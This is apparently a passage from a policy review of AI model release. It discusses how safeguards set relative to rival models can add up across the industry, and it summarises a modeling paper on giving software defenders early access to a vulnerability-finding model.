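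The main objection is that one careless developer could lower standards across the whole industry, even if every company assessed its rivals correctly. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this only a little, since a company can lower its safeguards almost to a rival's level and still keep such a promise. The decline could also be gradual. If ten companies lower their safeguards in turn and each step increases total risk by only 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though each company can call its own contribution small.

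Each company assesses the risk its own model adds, and nobody limits the total. Treating a chemical's risk separately in each town has the same problem. Comparing a model with its rivals still helps decide which safeguards achieve most, but it can't replace a limit on their combined risk. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

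### Releasing a model to defenders first

A developer can also divide access by time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory with a new AI system that helps both repair and exploit software flaws. The laboratory can release the system to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders a number of weeks before releasing it publicly. During those weeks, attackers keep using the previous system.

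After the laboratory chooses, a defender races to patch flaws before an attacker can exploit them. Each can attempt one step a week, and a better AI system makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch once the defender ships it. Each week of successful attack does damage in proportion to the share of users still unprotected.

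Landolt and colleagues' estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Mythos Preview, show why a head start could matter. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for one flaw gives these times:

| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
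| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

(These figures assume that the attacker does not work from the patch.)

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but increases the attacker's average lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead by 1.5 weeks. The paper's main argument is that protection depends more on the difference between the two sides' capabilities than on how capable they both are.

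The laboratory chooses how long the head start lasts by weighing the damage prevented against a penalty for each week of delay. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. In the two-flaw case, the 24-week head start cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to the model, and one of them, Mozilla, reportedly used it to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

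Landolt and colleagues then tested whether the choice would hold given uncertainty about the success rates. They drew 150 sets of rates for each of four upgrades from one model to the next. Early release to defenders was the best option in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

That range understates the uncertainty. The researchers estimated the weekly success rates, rather than measuring them, by giving test results to a single language model, GPT-5.1, and having it answer as five different security experts. The draws reflect how much the five personas disagreed, but the personas may share the same mistakes because one model played them all. The draws varied only the success rates, not the rules of the game or the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues chose a cost of delay from the range where the decision was not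 trivial, although they found that early release remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined.

Some simplifications make defenders look stronger than they are. The defender in the model can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, though Landolt and colleagues argue that this does not change the choice of release. A more serious problem for a release rule is the assumption that attackers get nothing from the new AI model until the head start ends and have no competing model to use. The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview suggests that a real head start would be less secure. If attackers obtained the AI model on the first day, the times in the second row of the table would apply, even though the official release was only to defenders.

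Results are less one-sided in Commey's model, which allows attackers to find substitutes. Early access for defenders was the best policy less often than immediate publication with safeguards, an option that Landolt and colleagues do not include. The case for releasing to defenders first is therefore strongest when the developer can keep attackers out, rivals are well behind, and defenders are ready to use the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* does not settle how long the early-access period should be because, as the paper acknowledges, its conversion of rounds into weeks has not been checked against any real release.
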